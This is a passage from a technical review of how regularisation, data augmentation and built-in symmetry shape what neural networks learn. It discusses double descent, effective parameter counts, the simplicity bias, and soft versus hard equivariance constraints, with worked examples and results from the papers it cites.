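Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that in a slightly more general version of this model, the error with the best penalty never rises as the model grows, whatever the true coefficients and number of examples. They also proved that the error with the best penalty never rises as data is added, whereas adding data can increase the error without one. In their example with 500 measurements, the expected error without a penalty is 1.00 with 250 examples, about 14 with 490 and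 0.50 with 1,000. The best penalty lowers these to about 0.89, 0.65 and 0.43.

Both proofs require inputs that vary equally in all directions. Nakkiran and colleagues also give a case where more data increases the error even when the penalty is tuned. In 98% of examples, only the first of two measurements is active and the label is exactly 1. In the rest, only the second is active and the label is 20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the lowest achievable expected error from just under 8.16 to just over 8.17. The best penalty is almost zero for the first measurement and enormous for the second, but a single coefficient sets both.

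Their experiments with networks agree with the theorem on model size. When they trained a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer on 500 pictures of clothing, test error peaked as they widened the network, and a tuned penalty removed the peak. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-100 for a million steps each. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent, but with the best decay for each width, it mostly fell as the networks grew. No single coefficient was best at every width, so anyone who enlarges a network may have to tune the penalty again. The search may also need to cover a wide range of strengths, because the error can fall, rise and fall again as the penalty's strength varies, as *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) discusses.

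### Counting effective parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that, for methods other than neural networks, double descent doesn't contradict the classical U-shaped curve. They re-examined experiments from the 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues that made double descent well known. One experiment first enlarged a decision tree by adding leaves. A single tree stops growing once each leaf contains only one kind of example, so Belkin and colleagues then added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. The error peaks exactly where the method of adding parameters changes. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, they got a classical curve, and when they varied only the number of trees, the error fell and levelled off. By switching from leaves to trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

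Linear regression undergoes a similar switch when the number of features reaches the number of examples $n$. Before that point, each new feature adds a coefficient to fit. Beyond it, the smallest-norm solution is the same as the result of a two-step method that first condenses all the features into $n$ directions without using the labels, then fits $n$ coefficients. Extra features improve the directions but don't increase the number of fitted coefficients.

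They then replaced the raw parameter count with an effective one. All the methods they studied predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$, and the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = n \times \text{average over new inputs of } \sum_i s_i(x)^2.$$

A method that copies the label of the nearest of 10,000 examples has 10,000 effective parameters, and one that averages the labels of the nearest five has 2,000. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error on MNIST against the number of effective parameters, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

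In the example with 200 measurements and no penalty, the model that uses 20 measurements has about 25 effective parameters. The number is about 1,000 with 90 measurements, 1,110 with 110 and 100 with all 200. The model with 50 measurements also has about 100 effective parameters, but its error is twice that of the full model because it leaves out three quarters of the signal.

This preserves the classical curve by measuring complexity differently. The class of functions grows throughout, but the effective number of parameters falls after the peak because of which exact fit the method selects. The result therefore fits the preference account better than the restriction account. Curth and colleagues leave open whether the same analysis works for deep networks. Wilson uses a different count, effective dimensionality, and reports that it closely tracks the second descent in a ResNet and in a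 linear model with random features. Curth and colleagues object that such a count, which comes from the curvature of the training loss, doesn't fall past the peak in linear regression and so can't explain the descent there.

### Weakening the preference for simplicity

Adding units tests the restriction account. To test the preference account directly, we would have to change which functions the network favours without changing which functions it can represent. This is difficult with ReLU networks, whose preference barely changes with the size of the initial weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used units based on tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. In these networks, larger initial weights weaken the preference for simple functions.

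The task was to learn a rule that answers yes or no to each of the 128 possible strings of seven bits. There are $2^{128}$ such rules, and a network with ten layers of 40 units can represent all of them. Training used 64 strings and testing used the other 64, so $2^{64}$ rules fitted the training data exactly. Each rule's complexity was measured by writing its 128 answers in a row and applying a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which is low when the row repeats a few patterns.

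Researchers drew random initial weights 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the probability of any particular function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the function's complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so the total probability is about the same at each level of complexity.

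A slightly weaker preference upsets this balance. If the probability falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of all rules with complexity $K$ grows as $2^{(1-\alpha)K}$. Rules of complexity 100 are then together 32 times as likely as rules of complexity 50 for $\alpha = 0.9$, and 34 million times as likely for $\alpha = 0.5$. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest rules were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average rule, but complex rules were so numerous that together they had most of the probability.

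Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network to zero training error from 1,000 random starts. When the correct rule was simple, the networks with the weaker preference made significantly more errors on the other 64 strings and typically learned rules more complex than the correct one. When the correct rule was very complex, both kinds did badly. Choosing at random among the rules that fit the training data was no better than guessing.

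They also compared the preference with a hard constraint, this time training on 100 strings and discarding every learned rule whose complexity exceeded a cap. If the cap was below the complexity of the correct rule, the learners typically couldn't fit the training data. The best cap equalled that complexity, which nobody knows in advance in a real problem. As they raised the cap further, the error of random choice grew in proportion to it, but allowing more complex rules hardly changed the error of the network with the strong preference.

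Larger initial weights could also have worsened the results by making gradient descent less effective. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned rules without using the optimiser. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity under random weights by the chance that the most accurate rules at that level would fit the training data. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both settings, so the preference probably accounts for most of the difference. However, they could not strengthen the preference much beyond its usual level, only weaken it.

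The evidence from images is more limited. Fully connected networks with layers of 200 units were trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Larger initial weights and more layers both raised the test error. Complexity was measured by estimating how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed, and random networks with larger weights scored higher. The advantage of a stronger preference for simple functions shrank when a quarter or half of the MNIST labels were corrupted. These problems were too large for the calculation that had worked on bit strings.

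### Simplicity in untrained networks

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the preference for simple functions in networks with random weights. They evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, usually two-dimensional. They then measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by the average frequency of its component waves, the average order of its component polynomials, and its size after Lempel–Ziv compression. The three measures agreed closely.

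Almost all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, regardless of their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections lowered complexity, and layer normalisation removed the effect of weight size. Width did not affect complexity, so widening a network enlarges the set of functions it can represent without changing its preference for simple ones. This fits the results from 2014.

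Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its adjustable weights are the strengths and offsets of a fixed set of waves, so with random weights its output looks like static. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless.

The dependence on weight size suggests that weight decay affects different networks differently. In a tanh network, smaller weights make simple functions more common. In a plain ReLU network without biases, shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor only rescales the output, so any simplicity that decay adds has to come from changing the weights relative to one another.

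### Training without the usual optimiser

Much of the literature attributes the preference for simple functions to stochastic gradient descent, either to the noise of small batches or to the gradient steps themselves. Full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step, removes the noise. Neyshabur and colleagues obtained almost identical results with a full-batch method, and Teney and colleagues cite later work in which full-batch gradient descent performs as well as stochastic gradient descent. In one case, Geiping and colleagues matched stochastic training on CIFAR-10 in 2021 by adding explicit regularisation. Explicit regularisation can therefore replace the noise, but the comparison doesn't show that modern networks need neither.

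Random sampling also removes the gradient. The experimenter repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that fit the training data. As Teney and colleagues describe it, Chiang and colleagues found that networks obtained this way generalised well as often as those trained by gradient descent. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the result with a different loss, but not with the network that has no preference among frequencies. This suggests that the preference for simple functions comes from the architecture. The method is practical only for small training sets, because each additional example makes a chance fit rarer.

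On these results, explicit regularisers play a smaller role than in the textbook account. Mingard and colleagues treat why large networks generalise at all as a separate question from how to improve one that already does. Regularisers mainly help with the second, and the gains can be large, as in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. Mingard and colleagues also expect that much of the recent progress in large models comes from preferences that the optimiser adds during training, which experiments with random weights can't detect.

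A regulariser can also change which function a network learns while barely changing its test accuracy. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, trained a transformer with 1.26 million weights to distinguish two kinds of particle jet, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. One version was penalised if its output changed when the jet's measurements were converted to a random new reference frame. The penalty lowered accuracy only from 94.2% to 94.0%, but it cut the largest curvature of the loss by 92%, and a smaller network could imitate the penalised model more closely than the unpenalised one. On jets from a related particle that was absent from training, accuracy was 76.6% without the penalty and 78.4% with it. These accuracies are averages over only three runs, and the spread between runs was as large as the gain on the unseen particle.

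### Tasks that need complex functions

Teney and colleagues tested networks on a complex function by training them to decide whether the sum of several whole numbers, divided by some $M$, leaves a remainder of at most $M/2$. As the sum rises, the answer switches between yes and no, more often for smaller $M$. A ReLU network learned the rule for $M = 10$, but for 7 and 4 it failed on new examples even though it could fit the training data perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier that raises the complexity of the functions the networks favour.

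In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned the shape of the function inside each unit from data. They represented the function by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An outer loop changed its shape to improve accuracy on held-out data, while an inner loop repeatedly trained new networks with it. They measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

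On four standard image collections, the learned shapes classified images only slightly better than ReLU, if at all. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a widely used smooth version of ReLU. All the networks were less accurate when they had to predict the label as a number, such as 7.0 for a picture of a seven. On this task, however, the learned shapes clearly beat ReLU, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The images and labels were the same in both cases, so the form of the output can affect how much simplicity is useful.

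In tabular data, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On 16 such data sets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and using learned activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied by data set, and for some it was low enough to suit ReLU.

The largest gains came on 22 arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, where average accuracy rose from 19.9% with ReLU to 61.5% with a single activation function learned from all 22. On modular addition, ReLU networks typically fit the training data long before they generalise, a delay known as grokking. A learned activation function nearly eliminated this delay and made training about ten times faster.

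A preference for simple functions can also hurt when the training data contain an easy clue that later disappears. The 2025 paper tested this with pictures that placed an MNIST digit beside a CIFAR-10 photograph, both of which indicated the correct label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and when only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. A learned activation function shifted the networks towards the photograph, but with enough further training they went back to relying mainly on the digit. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a simple answer fits the data for a problem that has gone unsolved for decades, it is probably a shortcut of this kind.

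Most of the networks in the 2025 paper were small and fully connected. Larger models may already offset the preference in other ways. Teney and colleagues suggest that the table a transformer uses to turn tokens into vectors may do this, because it can be as irregular as the task requires. The 2024 paper included a language model, GPT-2, but only with random weights. The text it generated was fairly repetitive, more so with ReLU units and less so with tanh or sine.

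An architecture's preference can be strong enough to look like a restriction. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) placed two classes of points on concentric circles in a plane, then set the plane in a space whose many other dimensions contained only noise. A fully connected network with one wide hidden layer learned to separate the circles however the plane was oriented. ResNet-18, which is far larger, seldom did so when the orientation was random, and lowered its training loss by fitting noise in other directions. Movahedi and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, which fixes from the start certain directions in the input space along which training can't change how the network's output curves. The failure alone doesn't show whether ResNet-18 can't represent the circular boundary in those orientations or can represent it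 but almost never learns it.

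## What data augmentation restricts

Data augmentation changes the training examples but not the architecture, so the network can still represent every function it could before, including one that labels a photograph a dog and its mirror image a truck. That function may have zero training loss on the original photographs. Its loss is high once the mirror images are added to the training set, so training is unlikely to produce it.

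### A penalty on disagreement between copies

With squared loss, we can work out exactly what augmentation adds. Let $f(t)$ be the prediction for a copy $t$ drawn at random from the copies of one image (the original among them), let $\bar f$ be the average prediction over those copies, and let $y$ be the label. The error $f(t) - y$ is the sum of $f(t) - \bar f$ and $\bar f - y$. When we square this sum and average over the copies, the cross term disappears, because $f(t) - \bar f$ averages to zero. This leaves

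$$\mathbb{E}_t\,(f(t)-y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \mathbb{E}_t\,(f(t)-\bar f)^2.$$

With squared error, the average loss over the copies is the loss of the average prediction plus the variance of the predictions. Suppose a network predicts 0.8 for an image and 0.4 for its mirror image, and the target is 1. The squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average prediction is 0.6, which has a loss of 0.16, and each prediction is 0.2 from that average, so the variance is 0.04.

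The variance penalises functions that give different outputs for copies of the same image, whatever the label is. The strength of the penalty depends on which transformations we choose and how often we apply them. If the mirror image appeared one time in ten, the variance in the example would fall from 0.04 to about 0.014. More data does not weaken the penalty, because both terms are averages over the same examples. In Wilson's polynomial, by contrast, the penalty stayed fixed while the fit term grew with the data.

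### Noise as a smoothness penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what happens when each copy is the original input plus a little random noise. Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance $\eta^2$ in each input, independently. A small step $\xi$ changes the prediction by about $\xi \cdot \nabla f(x)$, so the variance across copies is about $\eta^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$, and the average loss is roughly

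$$(f(x)-y)^2 + \eta^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

For a function of one input with a slope of 3, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.09. Where the function curves, noise also shifts the average prediction, which adds a term with second derivatives. Bishop shows that this term is negligible at the minimum if there is plenty of data and the network is flexible enough to match the average target at each input. Under these conditions, training with small noise gives the same function as training without noise but with a penalty on squared slopes, which is a form of Tikhonov regularisation.

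Bishop distinguished this kind of control, which penalises steep functions but still lets the network represent them, from "structural stabilization", which limits the number of weights.

For classification with cross-entropy, the formula in the paper implies that the penalty on the slope of a score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and about 0.01 at 99%. Small noise therefore smooths the scores mainly where the network is unsure, and steep scores incur little penalty where it is confident.

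Noise can move an image in any direction in the space of pixel values, but a slight rotation moves it in only one. Training on slightly rotated copies therefore penalises only the slope of the network's output in that direction. Tangent propagation, a method from 1992, penalises such slopes directly instead of training on rotated copies.

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (Dao, Gu and colleagues, 2018) derives a more general version of the decomposition above, for models that compute fixed features of an input and take a weighted sum of them. To a good approximation, the loss over augmented copies is the loss on the features averaged over those copies, plus a penalty proportional to the variance of the output across them. With squared loss, the approximation is exact and gives the original decomposition.

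They also compared the approximation with real augmentation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using rotation, cropping and blurring. In LeNet, a small convolutional network, training on the averaged features alone gave nearly the same model as training without augmentation. This suggests that in networks that learn their own features, most of augmentation's effect comes from the variance penalty.

### Averaging a model's outputs

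Instead of training on transformed copies, we can build the average into the model and use

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

as its prediction, where $G$ is a set of transformations. Suppose $G$ is a group, which means that it includes doing nothing, that any two of its transformations combine into another one in the set, and that each can be undone. Mirroring and doing nothing form a group of two. If we feed the mirror image into $\bar f$, the same terms appear in a different order and the sum is unchanged. In the example above, the model now predicts 0.6 for the image and for its mirror image.

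Averaging a network's outputs over each image and its mirror image restricts the functions the model can represent. In a typeface where "b" and "d" are mirror images, no setting of the weights lets the averaged model distinguish them, whereas a network trained with mirror-image augmentation could still represent the distinction.

The averaged model's loss also doesn't penalise differences between the predictions being averaged. If the target is 1, predictions of 1.8 and 0.2 average to 1 and give a loss of zero, while augmentation would give a loss of 0.64. If mirror images are as common as originals among new images and have the same labels, the decomposition also applies to the error on new data, so averaging removes the variance and can't increase the squared error. If the symmetry holds only roughly, averaging may discard useful information.

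Dao and colleagues compared augmentation with feature averaging in a kernel classifier, using rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction and rotated test images. Without augmentation, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 39.4% on CIFAR-10. Augmentation raised it to 97.6% and 45.3%, and averaging the features gave 97.6% and 45.2% in less than half the training time. Averaging the features is the same as averaging the outputs here, because the classifier is a weighted sum of features. But the averaged model was only approximately invariant, because two rotations of up to 15 degrees can add up to 30, so these rotations do not form a group.

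### A preference that more data cannot override

Strong enough evidence in the data overrides an ordinary soft preference. Augmentation is different because it changes the data.

Suppose we train a network to output 1 for "b" and 0 for "d", with equal numbers of each, and mirror each image half the time. Half the "b" shapes it sees are then mirrored "d"s with target 0, and half the "d" shapes are mirrored "b"s with target 1. Predicting 0.5 for both shapes gives the lowest squared loss, and more examples would not change that. If we mirrored only one image in ten, the best predictions would be 0.9 for "b" and 0.1 for "d", and the network would classify both letters correctly.

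So augmentation removes no function from the class, but when it applies all the transformations in a group equally often, it can prevent training from learning a distinction, however much data is available. This applies to the training images and their transformed copies. The augmented loss does not directly limit predictions on images unlike any of these.

### The dispute over effective capacity

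Zhang and colleagues count augmentation as an explicit regulariser, along with weight decay and dropout. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, object that weight decay and dropout reduce a network's effective capacity, whereas augmentation does not. Their longer paper, *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018), defines explicit regularisation as techniques designed "specifically and solely" to constrain effective capacity. Augmentation doesn't meet this definition, which depends on a technique's purpose, because people use it to add knowledge about images.

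Their theoretical argument is that weight decay and dropout shrink the class of functions in a generalisation bound, while augmentation in effect increases the number of examples. They concede that the copies are not independent, so the effective increase is smaller than the number of copies added. For a function that is already invariant to the transformations, there is no increase at all, because every copy has the same loss as the original.

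The contrast in capacity is hard to sustain under either meaning of "capacity". If capacity means the functions a network can represent, none of the three techniques reduces it, since a finite penalty and dropout also leave every function available. Arpit and colleagues instead define capacity as the functions that training returns on at least one data set, and augmentation does reduce that. If we mirror half the images and training reaches the minimum of the squared loss, it can't return a function that scores every lopsided image differently from its mirror image.

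Linear regression makes the problem plainer. For a linear function $w \cdot x$ and noise of variance $\eta^2$ in each input,

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\,(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2 = (w\cdot x-y)^2 + \eta^2\|w\|^2.$$

Here, training on noisy copies minimises the same objective as penalising the squared weights, so one can't reduce capacity while the other leaves it intact. Hernández-García and König themselves cite Bishop for the equivalence of weight decay and noise, but they state it too broadly, because in a deep network Bishop's penalty applies to the slopes of the output with respect to the input, not to the weights.

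### What the ablation measured

To support their position, Hernández-García and König trained two image networks with and without weight decay and dropout, using no, light or heavier augmentation. One network was All-CNN, which has only convolutional layers and 1.3 million weights. The other was a wide residual network (WRN) with 36.5 million. Light augmentation mirrored images and shifted them by up to 10%. Heavier augmentation also scaled, rotated and sheared them and changed their contrast and brightness. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, from the longer paper's fuller results. "With" and "without" refer to weight decay and dropout together.

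| Network and data | No augmentation: with / without | Light: with / without | Heavier: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.04 / 84.53 | 93.26 / 93.26 | 93.08 / 93.55 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-100 | 66.50 / 57.99 | 70.85 / 69.26 | 70.59 / 71.25 |
| WRN, CIFAR-10 | 91.44 / 89.56 | 95.01 / 94.71 | 95.60 / 95.47 |
| WRN, CIFAR-100 | 71.67 / 68.16 | 77.58 / 77.08 | 76.96 / 77.30 |

Weight decay and dropout raised accuracy by 1.9 to 8.5 points without augmentation, but with it they added at most 1.6 points and sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. For the wide residual network, Hernández-García and König report that the regularised version was better by only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100, and they consider neither difference significant. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. The 0.28-point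 difference matches the gap between the best result with regularisers, which used light augmentation, and the best without them, which used heavier augmentation. When both versions used heavier augmentation, the one without regularisers was ahead by 0.34 points.

The researchers kept the learning rate and other settings that the original designers had tuned for regularised networks, which probably put the unregularised ones at a disadvantage. They also averaged each network's predictions over ten lightly altered versions of every test image, so even the accuracies of networks trained without augmentation reflect some output averaging.

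The results are good evidence that weight decay and dropout add little accuracy to these networks once augmentation is in place, but this is not true of every network. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, with random cropping, Inception reached 89.31% without weight decay and 89.05% with it, but weight decay raised AlexNet's accuracy from 79.66% to 81.22%.

The ablation is weak evidence about capacity, because test accuracy doesn't show which functions a procedure can reach. Training on random labels is a more direct test, and the two kinds of regulariser look alike on it, since Inception memorised nearly all the random CIFAR-10 labels with either weight decay or augmentation. With augmentation, Zhang and colleagues measured training accuracy on newly altered images, so the network had also learned to give an image's arbitrary label to new rotations of it.

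Hernández-García and König also changed the depth of All-CNN without adjusting the regularisers. With light augmentation on CIFAR-10, adding three layers raised the unregularised network's accuracy from 93.26% to 93.46% but lowered the regularised network's from 93.26% to 85.04%. If weight decay and dropout did harm by using up capacity, the extra layers should have offset some of that harm. The drop fits better with their other explanation, that the strength of weight decay and dropout suited only the original architecture. A follow-up, *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks* (2019), repeats the claim about capacity, again based on accuracy.

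One of their measurements suggests that augmentation works by a different mechanism from weight decay and dropout. On CIFAR-10, the weights of the wide residual network had a norm of 139 without any regulariser. Heavier augmentation raised the norm to 170, while decay and dropout together, without augmentation, lowered it to 101. But these networks use batch normalisation, which cancels the scale of most weights, so the norms don't show which network computes the simpler function.

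### Classes that lose accuracy

Augmentation relies on the original label still being correct for the transformed image. This is usually a reasonable assumption for photographs, and in ImageNet runs by Zhang and colleagues, augmentation alone improved accuracy more than weight decay alone. But in all four ImageNet comparisons by Hernández-García and König, heavier augmentation gave lower accuracy than light augmentation, by between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

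A gain in average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes. The most common augmentation for ImageNet cuts out a random part of each picture, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Balestriero and colleagues reported in 2022 that this raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on some classes by as much as 20 points. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues explain why in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024). A small crop from a picture of a car may show only a wheel but still be labelled "car". The network then learns to answer "car" for wheels, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. This is the same conflict as with "b" and "d", except that it affects only some crops.

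This explains why applying augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, as Balestriero and colleagues did, still made accuracy on the other classes worse. Improving accuracy on "wheel" requires cropping the cars less severely. When Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the augmentation of the classes that attracted the wrong answers, accuracy on the affected group improved by 2.5%. The architecture was the same throughout, so the network had always been able to recognise wheels.

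They also found that much of the apparent harm came from how ImageNet scores answers. Many pictures contain several objects or fit several categories, but the original labels allow only one answer. With labels that accept every plausible answer, the average drop in accuracy for the 50 worst-affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1, and no class lost more than 11. As the cropping became more severe, accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the fuller labels it was highest with the most severe cropping.

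*The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the finding to methods that blend training images. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures the harm by how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes, and reports a method that limits this widening on five data sets.

### Symmetries that do not carry over

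A person who has seen nine digits in every orientation would expect the tenth to remain the same digit when rotated. Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, tested whether networks generalise in the same way. They rotated the MNIST digits to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and trained networks on all the images except the upright ones of a single digit, repeating this for each digit.

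A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did about as well on ordinary test images as on the training set, but much worse on the missing upright digits. Training for more than a thousand passes through the data did not help. The networks did better when the rotations were closer together, and with enough angles they recognised the missing digits.

Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods and predict from similarity to the training examples. An upright 5 may look more like an upright 3 than like a 5 tilted by 45 degrees. With smaller steps between angles, its nearest neighbours are other 5s, so similarity is enough to classify it. The theory is exact only for infinite width, but it matched the ordinary networks in their experiments. They conclude that standard networks have no mechanism for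 learning a symmetry that is not built into their architecture.

The decomposition of the loss supports the same conclusion, because its variance term compares only copies in the training set. Rotating only the other nine digits therefore puts no direct penalty on a network that treats an upright 5 differently from a tilted one.

Even when every training image appears in every orientation, a network's labels may still change with orientation on images unlike those it trained on. Perin and Deny cite theoretical work showing that the average output of an ensemble of networks can stay the same across orientations even on those images. For example, if the random starting weights favour neither left nor right, every starting point has an equally likely mirrored counterpart, and training on perfectly mirrored data keeps the two networks mirror images of each other. One network's output for an image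 is then the other's output for its reflection, so the average over all starting points is the same for both images. A single network has no counterpart to balance it, so it can still label an unfamiliar image and its reflection differently.

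## Built-in symmetry compared with learned symmetry

A network with built-in rotational invariance gives an upright 5 and a tilted 5 the same label under every setting of its weights, so it does this even before training on either image. A standard network has to learn the invariance from rotated copies or from a penalty on outputs that change with rotation. The two approaches use the same knowledge about the problem and differ only in whether it is a hard constraint or a soft preference.

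### An equivariant layer

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, so that mirroring it swaps $x_1$ and $x_2$. A layer without biases computes

$$y_1 = a x_1 + b x_2, \qquad y_2 = c x_1 + d x_2.$$

The layer is equivariant if swapping the inputs always swaps the outputs. After the swap, the first output is $a x_2 + b x_1$, which must equal the old second output, $c x_1 + d x_2$. This holds for every picture only if $a = d$ and $b = c$, so the layer has two free weights instead of four. Applying a ReLU to each output preserves equivariance, and so does stacking more such layers. If the last step adds the two outputs, the network gives the same answer for a picture and its mirror image.

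Other symmetries also lead to linear equations for the weights. If the matrices $\rho_{\text{in}}(g)$ and $\rho_{\text{out}}(g)$ describe how a transformation $g$ acts on a layer's input and output, its weight matrix $W$ must satisfy

$$\rho_{\text{out}}(g)\,W = W\rho_{\text{in}}(g) \quad \text{for every } g.$$

A program can solve these equations and train only the weights that remain free. For shifts of an image, the solution is convolution.

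Any other matrix is the sum of an equivariant part and a remainder:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\2&5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&1.5\\1.5&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&-0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

A hard constraint sets the remainder to zero. A soft preference makes it expensive.

### The gain from a correct constraint

A symmetry constraint can't increase the VC dimension of a class, but this doesn't prove that it improves predictions, because training might find a symmetric function anyway. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves a strict gain for squared error, assuming that the true function obeys the symmetry exactly and that an input is as likely as any of its transformed copies. For an invariant target, averaging a predictor's outputs over the transformations then lowers its expected error by exactly the variance of its predictions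 across copies, which is the same quantity that augmentation penalises. This reduction is greater than zero unless the predictor already has the symmetry. The result holds for neural networks as well as linear models.

For linear regression they also calculated the size of the gain. With $d$ independent Gaussian inputs of equal variance, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and $n > d+1$ examples, it is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n-d-1},$$

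where $k$ is the number of dimensions that the symmetry removes from the space of weights. Take 20 inputs, 121 examples and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. Ordinary least squares then has an expected error 0.05 above the noise. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, all 20 weights must be equal, so $k = 19$ and averaging removes 0.0475 of that 0.05. If the only symmetry is that the sign of one input doesn't matter, $k = 1$ and the gain is 0.0025. With 1,021 examples, both gains are a tenth as large.

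The assumption of exact symmetry matters more as data accumulate. Suppose the 20 true weights differ slightly, and let $\tau$ be the variance in the labels due to these differences. Fitting one shared weight beats fitting 20 separate ones only if $\tau$ is below about 0.05 with 121 examples, or 0.005 with 1,021. This is because more data reduces the estimation error that sharing a weight avoids, while the error from treating slightly different weights as equal remains.

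*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) extends the strict gain to kernel methods. For deep networks, the theorem compares a trained network with its own average, so it doesn't show how much better a network trained under the constraint would be.

### A free path beside the constrained one

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned the hard constraint into a soft one. Each layer's weight matrix is a sum $W = A + B$, where $A$ is equivariant and $B$ is free, and the loss includes the penalty

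$$\frac{\|A\|^2}{2\sigma_a^2} + \frac{\|B\|^2}{2\sigma_b^2}.$$

In their main experiments, $\sigma_a^2$ was 100,000 and $\sigma_b^2$ was 1. At those values, the penalty is about 0.0002 for the equivariant part of the two-pixel matrix above and 1.25 for the remainder. Training therefore uses $A$ for whatever an equivariant matrix can fit and $B$ for the rest. Because $B$ can be any matrix, the network can represent everything an unconstrained network can.

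The free path can also include equivariant weights, so the prior variance is $\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$ in equivariant directions and $\sigma_b^2$ in all others. The prior therefore penalises equivariant weights less, whatever the two values are. In tests, the error depended little on the exact values as long as $\sigma_a$ was large enough.

Finzi and colleagues compared this soft version with a fully constrained network and a free one on two physics tasks, inertia and a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, the soft version did about as well as the constrained network. When they broke the symmetry slightly, for example by adding wind to the pendulum, it did better than both. When they deliberately specified the wrong symmetry, it matched the free network, while the constrained network couldn't predict accurately. The trained networks also violated the symmetry more when the data did.

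They tested the idea with convolution on CIFAR-10. A fully connected network misclassified 37.6% of test images, a convolutional network 12.0%, and a fully connected network with a soft preference for convolution 12.6%. The network with the soft preference can represent the same functions as the plain fully connected one, so about 98% of the improvement from convolution didn't require removing any functions. The penalty may not account for all of the soft preference's benefit, though, because the extra path also changes the course of training. A gradient step on a shared weight in $A$ moves all its copies together.

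The soft version keeps every weight of the free network, so it saves no memory or computation, and it is sometimes less accurate than the better alternative. On one set of tabular data, which convolution doesn't suit, the mean squared error was 0.39 for the free network, 0.73 for the soft one and 1.34 for the convolutional one, although results varied widely between runs. Finzi and colleagues also trained networks to predict the movements of simulated robots. Over 100 steps, the soft preference cut the relative error from 3.9% to 2.75% for a swimming robot but raised it from 16% to 20% for an ant-like one. When they used the method to control a humanoid robot, training became unstable.

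### Image classifiers and small shifts

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them with attention, so their architecture doesn't enforce translation equivariance. Yet *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found that trained vision transformers are often more translation equivariant than convolutional networks. The study measured how much the output of 410 pre-trained classifiers changes when an image moves by a tiny amount. More accurate networks were more equivariant. Among equally accurate networks, equivariance did not differ significantly between convolutional and other architectures.

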